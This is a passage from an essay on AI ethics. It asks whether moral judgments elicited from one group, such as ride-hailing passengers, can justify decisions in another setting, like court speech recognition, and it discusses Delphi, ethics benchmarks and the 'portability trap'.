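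Suppose a speech company releases a recogniser with a large gap in accuracy between groups of speakers, because this saves money and the speakers it mishears can use another product. If every company did this, those speakers would have no better product to use, so the second reason would no longer hold and the plan fails. (In 2020, all five commercial systems that Koenecke and colleagues tested had the gap.) This argument doesn't rely on anyone's opinion about fares. But a company that cared only about saving money, and never considered whether speakers had alternatives, would pass, because every company can save money this way at once. Another principle would be needed to rule out its plan.

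Kim and colleagues have two more tests, which require agents to do as much good as they can and to respect other people's autonomy. Popular opinion can matter to these tests as a fact about the world. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap is fairly safe where drivers expect it and dangerous where they don't, so a survey of what drivers consider acceptable is evidence of how likely accidents are. Similarly, the company could learn from speakers' answers how much harm a wrong word does.

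In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) describes two cases that he thinks would pass all three tests but are wrong. In the first, people buy self-driving cars under a contract that keeps them locked inside unless they are about to do whatever most benefits others. In the second, everyone agrees that a car about to crash may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than the people in the car. McDonald thinks both arrangements treat people merely as a means, which another of Kant's principles forbids.

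Kim and colleagues can answer this objection because they offer their tests as necessary conditions and don't claim the list is complete. An action can therefore pass and still be wrong. McDonald's other objection is harder to answer. Adding the missing principle would require a machine to recognise when someone is treating a person merely as a means, and he doubts that this is a plain fact that can be observed. The same doubt applies to the disrespect that Choi and Choi see in unequal speech recognition.

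Getting from "is" to "ought" requires a moral premise, whether the judgments are new ones about speech or old ones about rides. Kim and colleagues consider the premise that machines ought to have our values, whatever they are, and ask what could justify it. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that people who have to live with a system should have a say in how it treats them. If that is right, the fact that speakers accept a recogniser gives a court some reason to use it, but the fact that passengers would accept it does not, however well their answers predict the speakers'. Even the speakers' acceptance doesn't guarantee that using it is right, since people can agree to terms that wrong them, as the buyers of McDonald's locking cars did.

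### Delphi and its critics

In 2021, researchers in Seattle released Delphi, an online system that gave a moral verdict on any situation a visitor described. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) explains that they trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, taken from existing collections of answers by paid online workers. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On new examples from the same collections, it gave the correct judgment 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model.

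Delphi also made strange mistakes, such as rating drum practice as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and accepting genocide "if it creates jobs". To look for bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi did not agree with 1.3 per cent of the sentences overall, and with 6 per cent of those about people's social and economic position. When they changed the wording to "should have the right", the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. The researchers concluded that Delphi had at least partly learned to distinguish how the world is from how it ought to be.

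*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that better accuracy would not make such a system safe. A program that answers "it's wrong" is telling people what to do, even if its makers meant only to describe opinion. Averaging opinions also works poorly for ethics. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come very close because the ox has a weight that someone can check. But a majority may hold unjust moral views, such as the prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe or the once widespread acceptance of slavery.

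Societies correct such views through argument, and Talat and colleagues think a system like Delphi hinders this. It relies on majority opinion but gives no one a chance to debate the result, which they call "populism without democracy". No one is clearly responsible for its verdicts, since the online workers never saw the new cases and the developers say they are only reporting what people think. Talat and colleagues also doubt that one population's judgments will transfer readily to another. In the Delphi sources that recorded workers' backgrounds, most workers were white Americans.

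Jiang and colleagues reply that people can describe moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has published people's moral views since 1981, and nobody treats it as a set of instructions. Jiang and colleagues warn against using Delphi to make real decisions. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that humanity hasn't agreed on moral principles and computer scientists shouldn't impose their own. They draw on a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's judgments and looks for the pattern behind them. Rawls later added that principles of justice must correct the pattern where it reflects shared prejudice, and Jiang and colleagues agree.

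Talat and colleagues objected that conflicting judgments can't produce a consistent ethics. Jiang and colleagues are right to reject this, because methods such as reflective equilibrium start from judgments that conflict. Their comparison of Delphi to the World Values Survey is less convincing. A survey reports what share of people in a country hold a view, so a reader can disagree with them. Delphi output "it's wrong" without indicating who held that view or how many of them did.

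The defence doesn't help the speech company anyway, because the company would be picking a recogniser based on a model's verdict, and Delphi's makers reject that kind of use. The company could still use the model descriptively, by reporting that it expects most people like the passengers in its survey to prefer Y′, but it would then have to say why their preference should count.

Talat and colleagues suggest that many systems need no moral model. A seat belt protects people without understanding ethics. A court could likewise adopt a minimum standard for every group, of the kind Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. The court would choose the standard openly, and others could challenge it.

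### Scoring a machine's ethics

A company might want to show its model is ethical by testing it on a benchmark, a standard set of cases with a way of scoring the answers. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no such benchmark is possible. Scoring answers requires correct answers to compare them with, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have any. Moral realists think they do, error theorists think all moral claims are false, and emotivists think that calling something wrong expresses a feeling rather than stating something that could be true or false.

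LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A good score against the players' answers would only mean that a car agrees with the players, so it would be misleading for the manufacturer to advertise the car as more ethical than a competitor's. LaCroix and Luccioni think buyers might then trust the car more than it deserves. Dilemmas are an especially poor choice for such a test because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer.

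The argument doesn't depend on moral realism being false, because even if there are moral facts, a developer needs some reason to think that a survey has found them. But "impossible" seems too strong, because some comparisons are easy on almost any view. For instance, the levelled-up recogniser W′ makes fewer errors than the levelled-down Z′ for both groups, so a model that ranks Z′ higher has failed, and the company can say so without settling what ethics is. Getting such comparisons right isn't enough to show that a model is good.

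LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people then have to ask whose values they are. The company could accurately claim that its model agreed with 85 per cent of the verdicts given by, say, 400 passengers in one city, but a court would probably notice that the passengers weren't witnesses.

### Tools outside their setting

Programmers learn early to write code that works anywhere. A program that sorts cases into two classes can predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will make a bad employee, and its author needn't know which. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit leads people into the "portability trap", the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another.

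Selbst and colleagues illustrate this with light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there, partly because the engineers hadn't considered how villagers would share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Every tool comes with assumptions about what the people around it will do, and a label such as "fair" encourages others to reuse the code without checking those assumptions.

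Suppose two courts use the same speech recogniser, which gets 8 more words per hundred wrong for one group of speakers than for another. In one court, a clerk checks each transcript against the recording and corrects nine errors in ten, which reduces the gap to 0.8. The other court has no such clerk, so the gap stays at 8. A test of the software alone would give the same result for both courts. Selbst and colleagues warn that systems may not transfer well even between courts, because local concerns about fairness differ. They also think the usual statistical methods for adapting a model are too limited, because these methods represent a new setting only as a change in how often features and labels occur together. Such methods would miss the difference the clerk makes, since the clerk is neither a feature nor a label.

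Practitioners seem to have trouble with ready-made tools. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) cites a 2021 study in which practitioners found free toolkits for measuring and reducing bias, including AIF360, Aequitas and Fairlearn, hard to adapt to their own systems and uses. This is only indirect evidence about moral models, because the toolkits don't predict anyone's judgment and some of the difficulty may have been ordinary software trouble. Still, if people struggle to fit a measure of unfairness to a new use, they can hardly expect a model of what people consider unfair to fit without work.

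### The cost of refusing

If nobody may reuse moral judgments, most systems will have none to use. Lee and colleagues needed a year and several sessions with each person to build one model for one charity, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out. Few companies will do this for every product. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring a system closer to local values, but adds that participation is hard to extend to a whole country and that people tire of consultations that change nothing. Meanwhile, Jiang and colleagues point out that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences. Buyl and De Bie similarly think that imperfect fairness tools remain valuable as part of a broader solution.

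This is a good argument against a ban. If the only alternative is an engineer's guess, a few thousand passengers' views on unequal service are probably better, and the engineer may find in them something he has overlooked. But it is usually also possible to ask a small number of the right people. Old answers can make this less work by showing which questions people disagree on and which hardly need asking.

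A borrowed model can also do harm that an admitted guess doesn't. An engineer who has guessed knows that nobody has asked the speakers, but one whose model is 85 per cent accurate may think that somebody has, and the company may then cancel a survey it would otherwise have paid for.

### Checks before reuse

If the company wants to sell its recogniser to courts and rely on a weight of b = 0.5 from its ride-hailing survey, it should first find out who gave the answers, in what role, and for what stated purpose. Some passengers may well speak the dialects that the recogniser mishears. Unless the survey recorded which dialect each passenger speaks, the company can't tell whether the average hides a disagreement between the people who lose from a gap and the people who don't.

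The next step is to look for conditions that stayed the same in every question, such as a fare shown in advance or a mistake that wastes only minutes. The survey can't show how much these conditions matter. Someone who knows courts should help, since a survey designer is unlikely to think of the court clerk.

The company should also write down exactly what it is borrowing, as a claim that can be tested. "People care about fairness" is too vague. A testable claim is that speakers consider a one-point gap in error rates between groups half as bad as a one-point rise in the average error rate. This implies, for example, that they would rather have 13 errors per hundred words for everyone than 14 for one group and 6 for the other. If most speakers prefer the unequal recogniser, the company should stop using a weight of 0.5 for the gap.

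To find out whether the borrowed weight suits speech recognition, the company has to ask people whose words the recogniser will transcribe. With 100 respondents, a result of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, just enough to show a majority. But if one person in eight speaks the dialect, a random sample of 100 will include only about 12 dialect speakers, so the company should recruit 100 of them separately. It should ask them which recogniser is better, whether a court may use either, and why. It should also decide what result would make it abandon the borrowed weight before it sees the answers, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away any disagreement.

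Some limits should hold whatever the survey finds. Even if most people did not mind when a recogniser reversed the meaning of a witness's testimony, the court would still owe the witness a correct record. Respondents, courts and companies can all be mistaken, so a witness needs a way to challenge the transcript and a named person at the court who must respond.
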